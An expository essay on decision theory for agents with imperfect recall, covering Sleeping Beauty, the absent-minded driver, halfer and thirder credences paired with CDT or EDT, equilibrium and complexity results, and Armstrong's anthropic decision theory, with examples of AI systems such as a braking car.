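To prove the first part, let p(v) be the probability, judged in advance, that awakening v takes place. Since each act pays separately, we can write pay(v, a) for the amount that act a contributes at v. Beauty's total payoff is the sum of these contributions, plus an amount that her acts cannot change. She has to act in the same way at awakenings she can't tell apart, so a plan assigns a single act to each information set I. The part of the ex ante expected payoff that comes from I is then

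sum over all v in I of p(v) × pay(v, a)

The act assigned to one set does not affect the part that comes from any other set, so the best plan makes each part as large as possible.

Now suppose Beauty wakes in I. If she is a thirder, her credence that she is at v is p(v) / T, where T is the total of the probabilities p for all the awakenings in I. If she follows CDT, she treats her acts at other awakenings as fixed, and in an additive game they add the same amount whichever act she now chooses. She therefore chooses the act with the highest value of

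sum over all v in I of (p(v) / T) × pay(v, a)

This is the earlier sum divided by T. Since T is the same for every act, dividing by it does not change which act ranks highest. Beauty therefore chooses the best act for I. The same reasoning applies to every other information set, so her choices together make up the best plan.

So nobody can make a fair Dutch book against her, because she could have avoided a sure loss by refusing every bet. The proof doesn't assume that the awakenings belong to the same person, so it also holds for Isbell's organisation of many agents.

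The AI in Conitzer's cars, where careful drivers cause one intervention and careless drivers two, can illustrate both parts of the proposition. Suppose that braking gently is worth 3 at each intervention with a careful driver and nothing with a careless one, while braking hard is worth 2 at each intervention with a careless driver and nothing with a careful one. (Conitzer uses these payoffs for Beauty.)

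| | Brake gently | Brake hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ex ante payoff per car | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 2 × 2 = 2 |
| Thirder with CDT | 1/3 × 3 = 1 | 2/3 × 2 = 1.33 |
| Halfer with CDT | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 2 = 1 |
| Halfer with EDT | 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 | 1/2 × 4 = 2 |

The halfer with CDT brakes gently and earns 1.5 per car, when braking hard would have earned 2, so it loses 500 over 1,000 cars. It makes this mistake because it splits its credence in a careless driver between two interventions and so gives each too little weight.

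A thirder with EDT makes the opposite mistake. If the payoff for braking gently with a careful driver rises from 3 to 5, braking gently becomes the better plan, with an expected payoff of 2.5 against 2 for braking hard. The thirder with EDT still brakes hard, because 1/3 × 5 = 1.67 is less than 2/3 × 4 = 2.67. Conitzer credits this example to an anonymous reviewer. Braking gently is the better plan whenever its payoff with a careful driver is above 4, but the halfer with CDT brakes gently whenever that payoff is above 2, and the thirder with EDT does so only when it is above 8.

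The halfer with EDT chooses correctly at every payoff in this example, because the AI has the same information at each intervention. Conitzer gives a simple additive game in which the same halfer chooses wrongly. A coin is equally likely to land on Heads, on Tails or on its edge. Beauty wakes once in a red room after Heads, once in a blue room after Tails, and once in each room after Edge. Pressing Left pays 3 after Heads or Tails and nothing after Edge, and pressing Right pays 2 at each awakening after Edge and nothing otherwise.

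The ex ante expected payoff is 2/3 × 3 = 2 for always pressing Left and 1/3 × 4 ≈ 1.33 for always pressing Right. In a red room, the halfer assigns probability 1/2 each to Heads and Edge. If she follows evidential decision theory, she assumes she would press the same button in a blue room.

Left: 1/2 × 3 = 1.5

Right: 1/2 × 4 = 2

So she presses Right, and by symmetry she does the same in a blue room. Some halfers would give Heads a probability above 1/2 here, because Heads leads to only one awakening. Conitzer therefore adds an awakening after Heads and after Tails, in a third kind of room where Beauty has nothing to do. Every world then contains two awakenings, and every version of halfing and thirding that he knows of gives Heads and Edge a probability of 1/2 each.

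### Runs whose output nobody uses

The proof also covers a case common in software, where a computer runs a program as a test or backup and discards the result. If the program can't tell such a run from a real one, the run belongs to the program's information set, and the designer may wonder whether it counts as an awakening.

The answer makes no difference to what a thirder with CDT chooses. A discarded run yields nothing whatever the program does, so it adds zero to the sum for every act. It increases T, but T never affects which act ranks first. For a halfer with CDT, the answer can matter a great deal, because extra runs in a world take credence away from the run that has consequences.

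Suppose the manufacturer adds test runs with realistic input to the cars that have careful drivers. The table gives the expected value of braking gently, then that of braking hard.

| Payoff for braking gently | Test runs per careful driver | Halfer with CDT | Thirder with CDT | Ex ante |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.5 and 1 | 1 and 1.33 | 1.5 and 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.75 and 1 | 0.75 and 1 | 1.5 and 2 |
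| 5 | 0 | 2.5 and 1 | 1.67 and 1.33 | 2.5 and 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.83 and 1 | 1 and 0.8 | 2.5 and 2 |

When braking gently is worth 3, a single test run switches the halfer from the wrong choice to the right one. When it is worth 5, two test runs do the reverse. The test runs affect no passengers in either case. The thirder makes the same choice each time, even though its credence in a careful driver changes, rising from 1/3 to 1/2 with one test run.

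Some pairings of credences and decision theory are more practical for a designer who can't say what an awakening is. If the AI uses halfer credences with CDT, the designer has to decide whether a test, a replay or a duplicate calculation on a spare processor counts as another awakening. With thirder credences and CDT, the designer can safely count all of these or none of them, as long as they have no consequences and the game is additive. Halfer credences with EDT are also safe here, because the AI considers what its act brings about in each world as a whole, and a run without consequences adds nothing.

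### Good payoffs from wrong beliefs

Thirders earn less in a game that James Shaw published in 2013, so their higher earnings in other games don't show that their credences are correct. In Shaw's Waking Game, Beauty wakes once after Heads and four times after Tails, and each time she presses Left or Right. After Heads, Left pays $400 and Right pays $200. After Tails, she receives $100 if she always presses Left and $200 if she always presses Right. If she mixes the two, she receives $200 if she pressed Left on Monday and $100 if she pressed Right. She can't randomise, and she is convinced that she makes the same choice at all her other awakenings.

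A thirder assigns a credence of 1/5 to Heads, 1/5 to Tails/Monday, and 3/5 to the remaining days. If she follows CDT, she calculates as follows.

| | Left now | Right now |
|---|---|---|
| If she presses Left at all other awakenings | $160 | $180 |
| If she presses Right at all other awakenings | $180 | $200 |

Right is better by $20 in both cases, so she always presses Right and receives $200. Always pressing Left would have given her an expected $250. Shaw shows that a thirder who follows EDT also presses Right, while halfers press Left under either theory.

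Conitzer doubts that this shows anything about credences, because the same thing can happen when nobody disagrees about them. His Three Awakenings game has no coin. Beauty wakes on three days and chooses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice, and $100 if she presses it three times. Suppose again that she expects to make the same choice on both of the other days. If she expects Left, pressing Right now raises her payoff from $200 to $300. If she expects Right, pressing Right now raises it from nothing to $100. With CDT, she therefore presses Right every day and receives $100, when pressing Left every day would have earned her $200. Nobody disputes that her credence should be 1/3 for each day. She does badly because the value of each act depends on the others and she can't coordinate them.

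In a slightly changed version of the game, Beauty does better with a plainly false belief. She has a 99 per cent chance of playing Three Awakenings and a 1 per cent chance of instead receiving $100 for each press of Left. She wakes three times in either case, so halfers and thirders agree that she should be 99 per cent confident that she is playing Three Awakenings. With that belief, she presses Right and wins $99 on average. If she mistakenly swapped the two probabilities, she would press Left and win $201 on average. Conitzer compares a Beauty who makes this mistake to someone who wrongly thinks that red comes up two-thirds of the time at roulette and happens to win.

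Neither game is additive, so neither contradicts the proposition, but they show that earning more is not in general a sign of having the correct credences. EDT avoids the trap in Three Awakenings, and Conitzer grants that this may count in its favour. CDT can also help in such games if the agent may randomise. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) reports that, in the setting Piccione and Rubinstein studied, a thirder who uses CDT and expects to follow the best plan elsewhere never has a reason to depart from it.

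Even in additive games, a halfer can deny that the ex ante payoff is what matters and argue that Beauty, once awake, should do what is best according to her current beliefs. Conitzer considers this reply respectable and claims only that his result shows "some merit" in being a thirder. He tries to answer it by imagining a Beauty who cares only about the next few minutes and receives chocolate as soon as she acts. Her choices should then match her beliefs, since she doesn't care what happens at other awakenings. But the case provides no new test of those beliefs, because the only remaining measure of success is her payoff at this awakening, and halfers and thirders disagree about how likely it is that this awakening follows Heads.

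### How far any belief will do

A designer has less reason than Beauty to dispute the standard, since the designer usually wants the system to do well overall. By that standard, Conitzer's suggestion holds for thirder credences with CDT in every additive game, but it holds for halfer credences with EDT only under narrower conditions.

The second pairing can be repaired if the AI treats its present choice as settling what it does throughout its current information set and as no evidence about what it does in any other. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) defines its version of EDT for double halfers this way. In the white room, Beauty would then count only the white-room bet and refuse it, and in the three-sided coin game she would press Left. In additive games this rule always leads to the same choices as thirding with CDT, because the AI again multiplies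 the probability of each world by the number of matching awakenings in it. The rule is hard to defend as an account of evidence, for the reasons Conitzer gives about white and black rooms, but a designer can still adopt it as a rule for making choices.

The repaired rule also works with Neal's method, which amounts to applying the Halfer Rule to all of an agent's evidence. If a program's runs always differ in some detail, each information set contains at most one run per world, and the repaired rule gives the same result as CDT. If the program is replayed exactly, its credence in Heads stays at 1/2, and it needs the repaired rule to avoid Hitchcock's Dutch book.

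Neither pairing works for other beliefs. Lewis's halfer loses money to Draper and Pust's Dutch book whether she follows CDT or EDT. The repaired rule doesn't help her, since she has only one awakening to consider once she knows it is Monday. An agent can also lose money by letting a theory of time change its credences. If belief in the growing block raised a thirder AI's credence in a careful driver from 1/3 to 0.375, the AI would brake gently when doing so is worth 3.5, because 0.375 × 3.5 is slightly more than 0.625 × 2. It would then earn 1.75 per car instead of 2. With realistic figures, the loss would be too small to notice.

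A designer could always correct for such credences with a decision rule that multiplies each payoff by the missing factor. But to know which factor to use, the designer would first have to know the best plan, or at least how to weigh the awakenings to find it. The search for the right decision theory then relies on ex ante payoffs from the start, so it is unclear why the AI needs credences to choose at all. Credences may still matter for other purposes, such as telling a human operator how likely the driver is to be careful. A halfer system will report 1/2 and a thirder system 1/3, even if the two always brake in the same way.

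## The absent-minded driver and general results for games of imperfect recall

Conitzer proved that a thirder who follows causal decision theory (CDT) earns as much as possible, but his proof covers only additive games, where each act adds its own payoff to the total. Often the value of an act depends on what the agent does on another occasion that she can't tell apart from this one. The standard example is the absent-minded driver, which Piccione and Rubinstein introduced in 1997.

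The driver is in a bar late at night, planning his trip home. He has to take the highway and leave it at the second exit, which is worth 4 to him. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, worth 0. If he drives past both exits, he can't turn back and has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another. He knows all of this in the bar.

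### The plan and the exit

The driver has to give himself the same instruction for both exits. If he can't randomise, his best plan is always to continue, which earns 1, since always exiting earns 0. Tossing a coin at each exit is better and earns 1.25 on average. More generally, if he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of this expression is 4 − 6p, so the payoff is highest when p is 2/3, and it is then 4/3.

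Randomising helps only because the driver is absentminded and can see two exits on one trip. Isbell showed in 1957 that without absentmindedness, some plan that doesn't randomise always does at least as well. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives the practical example of a system that recommends content on many people's phones but can't communicate with the phones for a day. If it follows a fixed rule, it shows every user the same content and learns very little, so it should choose at random on each phone.

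Suppose first that the driver can't randomise, has planned to continue, and now sees an exit. He thinks he is equally likely to be at either exit, so exiting seems to be worth 1/2 × 4 = 2, while continuing is worth only 1. He therefore wants to change his plan, although his preferences haven't changed and he knew in the bar that he would see an exit. But if this reasoning makes him exit now, it would have made him exit at the first exit too. So he must be at the first exit, where he ought to continue.

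The conflict remains if he can randomise. Under the plan to continue with probability 2/3, he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so his credence that he is at the first should be 3/5. Suppose he can now choose a new probability q for this exit and any later one. He expects

3/5 × (4q − 3q²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3q)

This expected payoff is highest when q is 1/3, which gives 1.8, while keeping to 2/3 gives 1.6. Piccione and Rubinstein found that the only plan he would not want to revise in this way is to continue with probability 4/9. That plan's expected payoff, calculated at the bar, is only about 1.19.

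### What the driver controls

In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) agree that the driver has different things to consider in the bar and at an exit, but deny that this produces a paradox. They argue that at an exit he can decide only what he does there, not what he does at the other exit, though he knows that he would reason the same way at both. He should therefore compare his two actions while assuming that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit.

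Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

Exiting and continuing are equally good for the driver, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had described the same calculation in their original paper, where they treated the decision at each visit to an exit as made by a separate self.

This reply seems right about the proposed switch to 1/3. The driver expected 1.8 from the switch partly because he thought there was a 2/5 chance that he was at the second exit, having followed the old plan at the first. But if he always reasons this way, he switches at the first exit too, and earns 1 on average, less than he would have earned under the old plan.

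The reply works only if the driver can randomise. If he can't, neither action is stable. If his plan is always to continue, he wants to exit, and if his plan is always to exit, he knows he is at the first exit and wants to continue just this once. The forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* counts this against the approach, since one plan is still best when he chooses in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, object that nobody has to assume that random devices are available, and they think the paradox is strongest without them.

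They also ask why the driver should regard a change in his present action as no evidence about what he will do when the same circumstances arise again. To show that he might control a later exit without magic, they imagine a program that calculates the rational probability of continuing whenever he reaches an exit. He can type Y to follow its advice, or N to erase the program and continue with some other fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program says 2/3, the alternative is 1/3, and he believes that he typed Y at any earlier exit. He then expects 1.8 from N and 1.6 from Y. (According to Piccione and Rubinstein, the only advice he would never want to overrule is to continue with probability 5/9. The arithmetic gives 4/9, so they seem to have swapped continuing and exiting.)

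Other replies make different assumptions about what the driver can change. Halpern has him reconsider his plan only at the first exit, where 2/3 is still the best choice. Piccione and Rubinstein find this hard to justify. They ask why, if the driver can infer from his wish to change the plan that he is at the first exit, he can't also infer something from having no such wish. The economist Pierpaolo Battigalli assumes that an agent can't send new orders to later selves who would also have acted under the old plan. This suits some teams, but an artillery officer who can't see the battlefield or be given an adequate description of it can still receive an order to fire. Similarly, a person may forget a detailed report but remember the conclusion she drew from it. Who can tell which situations apart doesn't determine whether a decision can be passed on in this way, so a designer has to specify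 that separately.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa replaces the driver with two agents who are equally likely to reach an exit first, each of whom takes the other's behaviour as given. In the stable arrangement where they behave alike, both continue with probability 2/3. In another, one always exits and the other always continues. Half the time the one who exits goes first and they earn 0. Otherwise they earn 4, so the average is 2. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that the original driver can't achieve this. Two copies of one program couldn't either, unless something distinguished them. The higher average depends on whether the two decisions can follow different instructions, which a designer can check without deciding whether one agent or two are making them.

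*Remarks on the absentminded driver* also concludes that the case involves no serious dynamic inconsistency. Piccione and Rubinstein were still not convinced that the problem has one correct resolution. In their view, formal theory can clarify several reasonable ways of analysing the problem but gives no basis for choosing among them.

### Beliefs that depend on the plan

Sleeping Beauty's actions don't affect how often she wakes, whereas the driver's plan affects how many exits he sees. General rules for belief therefore have to take the plan into account. Let P(h) be the probability, under the agent's plan, that she passes through point h, and let V be the sum of these probabilities over all the points in her information set. V is the average number of times she visits the set. Generalised thirding assigns the following credence to being at h:

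P(h) / V

Generalised double halving starts with complete histories. Let P(z) be the probability of history z and R the probability that the agent reaches the information set at least once. Her credence in z is

P(z) / R

if z passes through the set, and 0 otherwise. These are general forms of the two rules for dividing up an information set that Piccione and Rubinstein compared.

The driver reaches an exit 1 + p times on average, so a thirder's credence in being at the first exit is 1/(1 + p). A double halfer was certain he would see an exit, so he gives each of the three possible trips the same probability he gave it in the bar. This doesn't settle his credence about where he is on the trip. If he divides each trip's probability equally between the exits he sees on it, his credence in being at the first exit is 1 − p/2. When p is 2/3, the thirder's credence is 3/5 and the double halfer's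 is 2/3.

Under CDT, the driver assumes that his current choice does not affect what he does at the other exit. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), he assumes that he will use the same probability at both exits. EDT here means the repaired form, which treats a choice as evidence only about the current information set.

The table shows what each combination recommends. With CDT, the driver settles on the p that makes exiting and continuing equally good. With EDT, he chooses the p with the highest expected payoff, recalculating his credences for each p he considers. The figures follow arithmetically from these assumptions, and the last column is the average payoff as judged in the bar.

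| Pairing | Condition | Probability of continuing | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 4p = 4 − 2p | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| EDT with double halving | maximise 4p − 3p² | 2/3 | 1.333 |
| CDT with halving | 3p² − 13p + 8 = 0 | about 0.74 | 1.316 |
| EDT with thirding | maximise (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p) | about 0.53 | 1.275 |

The halfer with CDT continues too often because he gives too little credence to being at the second exit. The thirder with EDT makes the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to trips on which he sees two exits. A commenter on the forum post derives the same formula and objects that such a trip involves two decisions but only one payoff. Unlike the thirder with EDT, the driver who arrived at 4/9 held his credence about which exit he was at fixed while he considered changing his plan.

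Some decision theorists defend 0.53 as the rational choice at an exit, even though 2/3 is the best plan in the bar. Piccione and Rubinstein mention that Ken Binmore and Barton Lipman also gave arguments for departing from the best plan. For a designer who wants the highest average payoff, however, 0.53 is worse, though by less than 5 per cent.

A driver with a thirder's credences also values the trip at 4/3 in the bar but at 8/5 when he reaches an exit. Adam Grove and Halpern noticed that he would therefore refuse an offer at the exit that he would have considered fair in the bar. This change doesn't depend on his having a decision to make. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) shows that probabilities can change without new information, using the example of a passenger in a car that exits or continues at each intersection with probability 1/2. If the passenger is a thirder,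 her credence that the car will pass both exits rises from 1/4 to 1/3 when she sees an intersection. A double halfer's credence stays at 1/4, and a double-halfer driver still values his trip at 4/3.

### Which pairings keep the best plan stable

The driver's case follows a general pattern. A plan is stable if the agent finds no reason to change it at any information set she might reach. In a 2022 working paper, Caspar Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that in every single-player game of imperfect recall, a plan that is best ex ante is stable for a double halfer with EDT. Any plan that is stable for her is also stable for a thirder with CDT. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives its own proof and calls stable plans equilibria.

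For the first part, we can consider one information set and hold the plan fixed everywhere else. What the agent does in that set can't affect whether she ever reaches it, or any history that never passes through it. A double halfer with EDT therefore tries to maximise the part of the ex ante payoff that comes from histories through the set, divided by a constant. If the plan is already the best, she can't improve this payoff, because doing so would improve the whole plan.

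For the second part, suppose a thirder with CDT could gain by choosing a different action just once, and suppose the plan is changed to make that action slightly more likely at every visit to the set. If the change is small enough, the agent will hardly ever deviate twice in one history, so the gains from single deviations determine whether the ex ante payoff rises. More exactly, the slope of the ex ante payoff equals the thirder's gain multiplied by V, the average number of visits. The ex ante payoff would therefore rise, and the double halfer with EDT would also have had a reason to change the plan. In the driver's case, the gain from continuing instead of exiting is (4 − 6p)/(1 + p), and multiplying it by V = 1 + p gives 4 − 6p, the slope of his ex ante payoff.

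The theorem is compatible with stable plans that are not optimal. In an example adapted from Grove and Halpern, someone waits at each exit and offers the driver 1.5 to end his trip there. If he always accepts, he earns 1.5, which is more than the 4/3 he expects from his old plan. But a thirder with CDT who is following the old plan assumes he would refuse at the other exit. Once he sees an exit, he values the trip at 1.6, so he refuses there too. A double halfer with EDT considers accepting at both exits together and sees that 1.5 is better. In games with only one information set, his stable plans are always optimal.

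The agent can also go wrong in games with more than one information set. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example in which the agent chooses Left, Centre or Right at one information set and X or Y at another. If she starts with Left, she faces the first choice again without knowing that she has already made it. She earns 5 for Left, then Right, then X, 1 for Right and then Y, and nothing otherwise.

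| Plan | Average payoff | Stable for a double halfer with EDT | Stable for a thirder with CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, then X | 0 | no | yes |
| Right, then Y | 1 | yes | yes |
| Left or Right with probability 1/2 each, then X | 1.25 | yes | yes |

A thirder with CDT can get stuck on the first plan because she needs both Left and Right to earn 5, and changing one action isn't enough. The double halfer with EDT doesn't get stuck there, because she can change her behaviour throughout the first information set. But she can get stuck on the second plan, because she should always choose Right as long as she expects to choose Y, and she should choose Y as long as she always chooses Right. She would have to change both choices at once to reach the best plan.

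The same thing can happen to a team with a shared goal. Each member may be doing the best she can given what the others do, even though a different joint plan would be better for all. This can happen without absentmindedness. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agent who makes two choices and has forgotten the first by the time she makes the second. She can be stuck with an inferior pair of choices because changing either one alone doesn't help. When there is no absentmindedness, the thirder with CDT and the double halfer with EDT have the same stable plans.

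### How hard it is to find a plan

Every finite single-player game has a best plan, so by the theorem it also has at least one stable plan for each of these two pairings, though this does not mean a stable plan is easy to find. With perfect recall, a computer can find the best plan in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the game. Problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time belong to the class P.

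Forgetting makes the task much harder. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* shows this by turning logic puzzles into games. A puzzle contains many clauses, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and solving it means assigning truth values to the letters that satisfy every clause. In the game, chance picks a clause, and someone asks the agent for the truth value of each of its three letters in turn. Each time, she sees only the letter and has forgotten her earlier answers. She earns 1 if her answers satisfy the clause and 0 otherwise. If she knew the clause and remembered her answers, she could easily satisfy it. Without that knowledge, she can be sure of earning 1 only by solving the whole puzzle, because her answers must satisfy any clause that chance might pick.

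Puzzles of this kind are NP-complete, which means they are among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows a fast method for solving all such problems, and most researchers believe there isn't one. The difficulty doesn't depend on absentmindedness, since the agent in the puzzle game never faces the same question twice.

Stable plans can be easier to find. A thirder with CDT has no reason to change a plan exactly when no small change in its probabilities produces a first-order gain in the ex ante payoff. Such a plan is called a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point. A program can look for these plans with gradient methods, which repeatedly adjust the probabilities in the direction that raises the payoff fastest. But it might stop at the plan of Centre and X in the example above, where the slope is zero. Moving a probability of 0.1 from Centre and splitting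 it equally between Left and Right would raise the payoff only from 0 to 0.0125, and for smaller changes the gain shrinks with the square of the change.

*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends these results to games with several players and summarises the known results. In the table, "high precision" means the permitted error can shrink exponentially as the game grows, and "moderate precision" means it shrinks only polynomially.

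| Task | Complexity | What this means |
|---|---|---|
| One agent: decide exactly whether some plan reaches a target payoff | ∃ℝ-complete | As hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers |
| One agent: the same, to high precision | NP-complete | Solutions are easy to check, but there is no known fast method for finding them |
| One agent: find a stable plan for a double halfer with EDT, to high precision | PLS-complete | Step-by-step improvement must eventually stop, but may take extremely many steps |
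| One agent: find a stable plan for a thirder with CDT, to high precision | CLS-complete | A search by continuous improvement, no harder than PLS and probably easier |
| One agent: find either kind of stable plan, to moderate precision | P | A computer can do it in polynomial time |
| Several players: decide whether a Nash or EDT equilibrium exists, to high precision | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Probably harder than NP, because one must find a set of plans and also rule out every profitable change to them |
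| Several players: find a CDT equilibrium, to high precision | PPAD-complete | A solution must exist by a fixed-point argument, but there is no known fast way to find it |

The results for EDT in the third and fifth rows assume a fixed limit on the number of actions at each information set. Without that limit, even approximating a stable plan for the double halfer with EDT is hard, because in games with one information set, finding a stable plan amounts to finding the best plan. Exact solutions are also a problem because in some games every stable plan includes irrational probabilities, which a computer can't write out in full.

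A game of imperfect recall with several players may have no Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of plans in which no player can gain by changing only her own. Every finite game with perfect recall has one. *Imperfect-Recall Games* gives an example without one. A footballer taking a penalty chooses left or right before the whistle and again just before she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. She can shoot properly only if the two choices match, and then she wants the goalkeeper to jump the other way. If either player favours one side, the other can exploit it. But if both choose at random each time, the footballer's two choices often differ, and she would do better by always picking the same side. She could solve the problem by tossing one coin in advance and following it both times, but she would have to remember the result.

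Every finite game has an equilibrium if each decision takes all the others as given. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extend Piccione and Rubinstein's approach of separate selves to several players and prove this result for each of the four kinds of equilibrium they define.

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* discusses whether the relative ease of finding stable plans for a thirder with CDT is a reason to prefer that pairing. It may be a reason for a designer with limited computing time. But those plans are easier to find because the standard for them is lower, and even a plan that earns 0 can meet it. Deciding whether some stable plan reaches a given payoff is NP-hard for both pairings.

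## Choosing the policy directly, and what a designer must still decide

A designer who judges each pairing of beliefs and decision theory by its ex ante payoff could use that payoff to choose the agent's policy directly, leaving out the beliefs. The agent would follow the policy at each awakening without any credence about which awakening it was. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that Beauty herself can decide this way.

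He thinks probability is the wrong tool for Sleeping Beauty's problem, because being right half the time could mean being right in half of her guesses or in half of the experiments. He therefore uses only what halfers and thirders agree on: the chance of each toss result, the fact that her awakenings are alike, and what she wants.

### What Beauty should pay for a bet on Tails

Each time Beauty wakes, a machine offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed Tails. What is the most she should pay for it?

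Suppose she is devoted to some cause and gives it everything she wins. On Sunday she can work out what happens if she buys the coupon for x pounds whenever she wakes. After Heads the cause loses x, and after Tails it gains 1 − x twice.

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

This is positive if x is below 2/3, so Beauty should pay up to about 67p, just as a thirder who follows causal decision theory (CDT) would. The answer is the same if she keeps the money but wants to maximize the total wellbeing of all her awakenings.

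Now suppose she regards the awakenings as separate people and cares about their average wellbeing. After Tails each gains 1 − x, so the average gain is also 1 − x.

1/2 × (−x) + 1/2 × (1 − x) = 1/2 − x

She should then pay no more than 50p, which is a halfer's price. If the average also includes n people whom the bet doesn't affect, her highest price is (2 + 2n)/(4 + 3n). With ten such people it is about 65p, and with billions it is almost 67p. These prices match the credences in Tails that the Self-Sampling Assumption gives when the reference class contains n other people. Armstrong concludes that a halfer's difficulty in choosing a reference class closely resembles an average utilitarian's difficulty in choosing whose wellbeing to average.

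Selfishness is harder to define. In a variant with no Sunday Beauty, an incubator creates one woman after Heads and two after Tails. Armstrong calls the two women Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and they are alike except for these labels. After Heads, the incubator is equally likely to create either. A selfish Beauty ignores what Snow White wins after Tails. But there is also a Heads world in which Snow White exists and Beauty doesn't. Beauty cares about Snow White in that world if she identifies herself with her psychology, which Snow White shares, but not if she identifies herself with a particular body.

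| What Beauty values | Heads, Beauty exists (chance 1/4) | Heads, Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total wellbeing | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 2/3 |
| Average wellbeing | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |
| Her own, identified by body | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 2/3 |
| Her own, identified by psychology | −x | −x | 1 − x | 1/2 |

Armstrong needs three principles to turn these sums into advice. The first, that Beauty can commit herself on Sunday to a later decision, is enough for the original problem. The women from the incubator have no earlier self who could commit them, so the second principle is that it makes no difference how a decision problem came about. He asks whether Beauty would pay to recover her memories of life before the experiment for long enough to decide about the coupon, and thinks she shouldn't. The third principle, for selfish agents, is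 that two problems call for the same choice if they offer the same combinations of decisions with the same utilities. A causal decision theorist could object that this treats the women's decisions as one. Armstrong replies that even she would want other agents, including her own future copies, to follow the principle.

Armstrong extends the approach to agents who are not exact copies. Suppose each woman has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the coupon's colour and valuing it at 5p more. They can still safely assume that they will decide alike if the price is below 2/3 or more than 5p above it, because if both believe this, they will make it true. He calls this a self-confirming linking. An agent who follows his anthropic decision theory adopts these linkings with anyone who will do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary chances. Agents who differ more than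 this must also agree on how to divide the gains from cooperating, and he does not supply a method for doing so.

### Whose payoffs count

These calculations require no credence in Heads, but someone must still decide whose payoffs count, and that can raise questions about the self. Before Beauty can decide whether to pay 60p, she has to know whether Tuesday's winnings matter to her on Monday. If they matter only because the woman who wakes on Tuesday will be her, she needs a view about personal identity. Armstrong thinks we should instead start with what an agent cares about and derive a useful concept of identity from that. He also doubts that selfishness is a stable concept, since agents who can redefine it will have reasons to do so.

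This reversal is more useful to a designer than to Beauty. A designer can pay all the winnings into one account and tell the system to maximise the balance. The highest price worth paying is then 2/3, whatever selves are. Beauty can't do the same, because she already cares about some people more than others and choosing a definition won't change that.

Her price can also depend on how she values money. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) has her maximise the growth rate of her wealth, and concludes that her betting strategy is then the same before and after she wakes, and that no Dutch book works against her. Suppose, for example, that at each awakening she stakes a fraction f of her current wealth on Tails at even odds. Her expected growth, measured in logarithms, is

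1/2 × ln(1 − f) + 1/2 × 2 ln(1 + f)

This is highest when f is 1/3, which is also the best stake on a single bet for someone with a credence of 2/3 in Tails. The logarithms of successive gains add up, so this is another additive game, and a thirder does well in it.

### Functional decision theory and late extortion

Armstrong describes his theory as a special case of functional decision theory (FDT). *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) presents FDT as a rival to CDT and to evidential decision theory (EDT). An FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best effects, counting the effects everywhere that procedure runs. Ben Levinstein and Soares defend FDT in *Cheating Death in Damascus*.

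The standard test is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take only an opaque box, or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. An agent that follows CDT takes both boxes, since its choice can't change what is in them. An agent that follows FDT takes only the opaque box, because the predictor's forecast depends on the same procedure as the agent's choice. Even if both boxes are transparent and the agent can see the million, FDT still recommends taking only the million-dollar box, while EDT recommends taking both.

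FDT differs from EDT in other cases too. Suppose a reliable predictor knows whether a house has termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 if there are no termites and she will pay, or if there are termites and she won't. An owner who follows EDT pays, because paying would be evidence that there are no termites. An owner who follows FDT refuses, because a policy of paying would cost her $1,000 whenever the house is sound and would never prevent damage.

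Conitzer thinks there is something right in this line of thought, and that a designer, who can commit a system in advance, might as well do so. But he finds one implication unacceptable. In his example, an entity predicts your actions perfectly and will give you $100 if it believes you would otherwise do something disastrous for everyone, equivalent to a loss of $1,000. You learn about this only after it has decided not to pay. According to Conitzer, FDT still requires you to cause the disaster, which he calls an all-too-late extortion attempt.

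Soares defends such verdicts in general in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), though he does not discuss this example. He writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". A predictor has to imagine what an agent would do in situations that may never arise. If the agent really would cause the disaster after a refusal, a perfect predictor foresees this and pays, so the refusal never happens.

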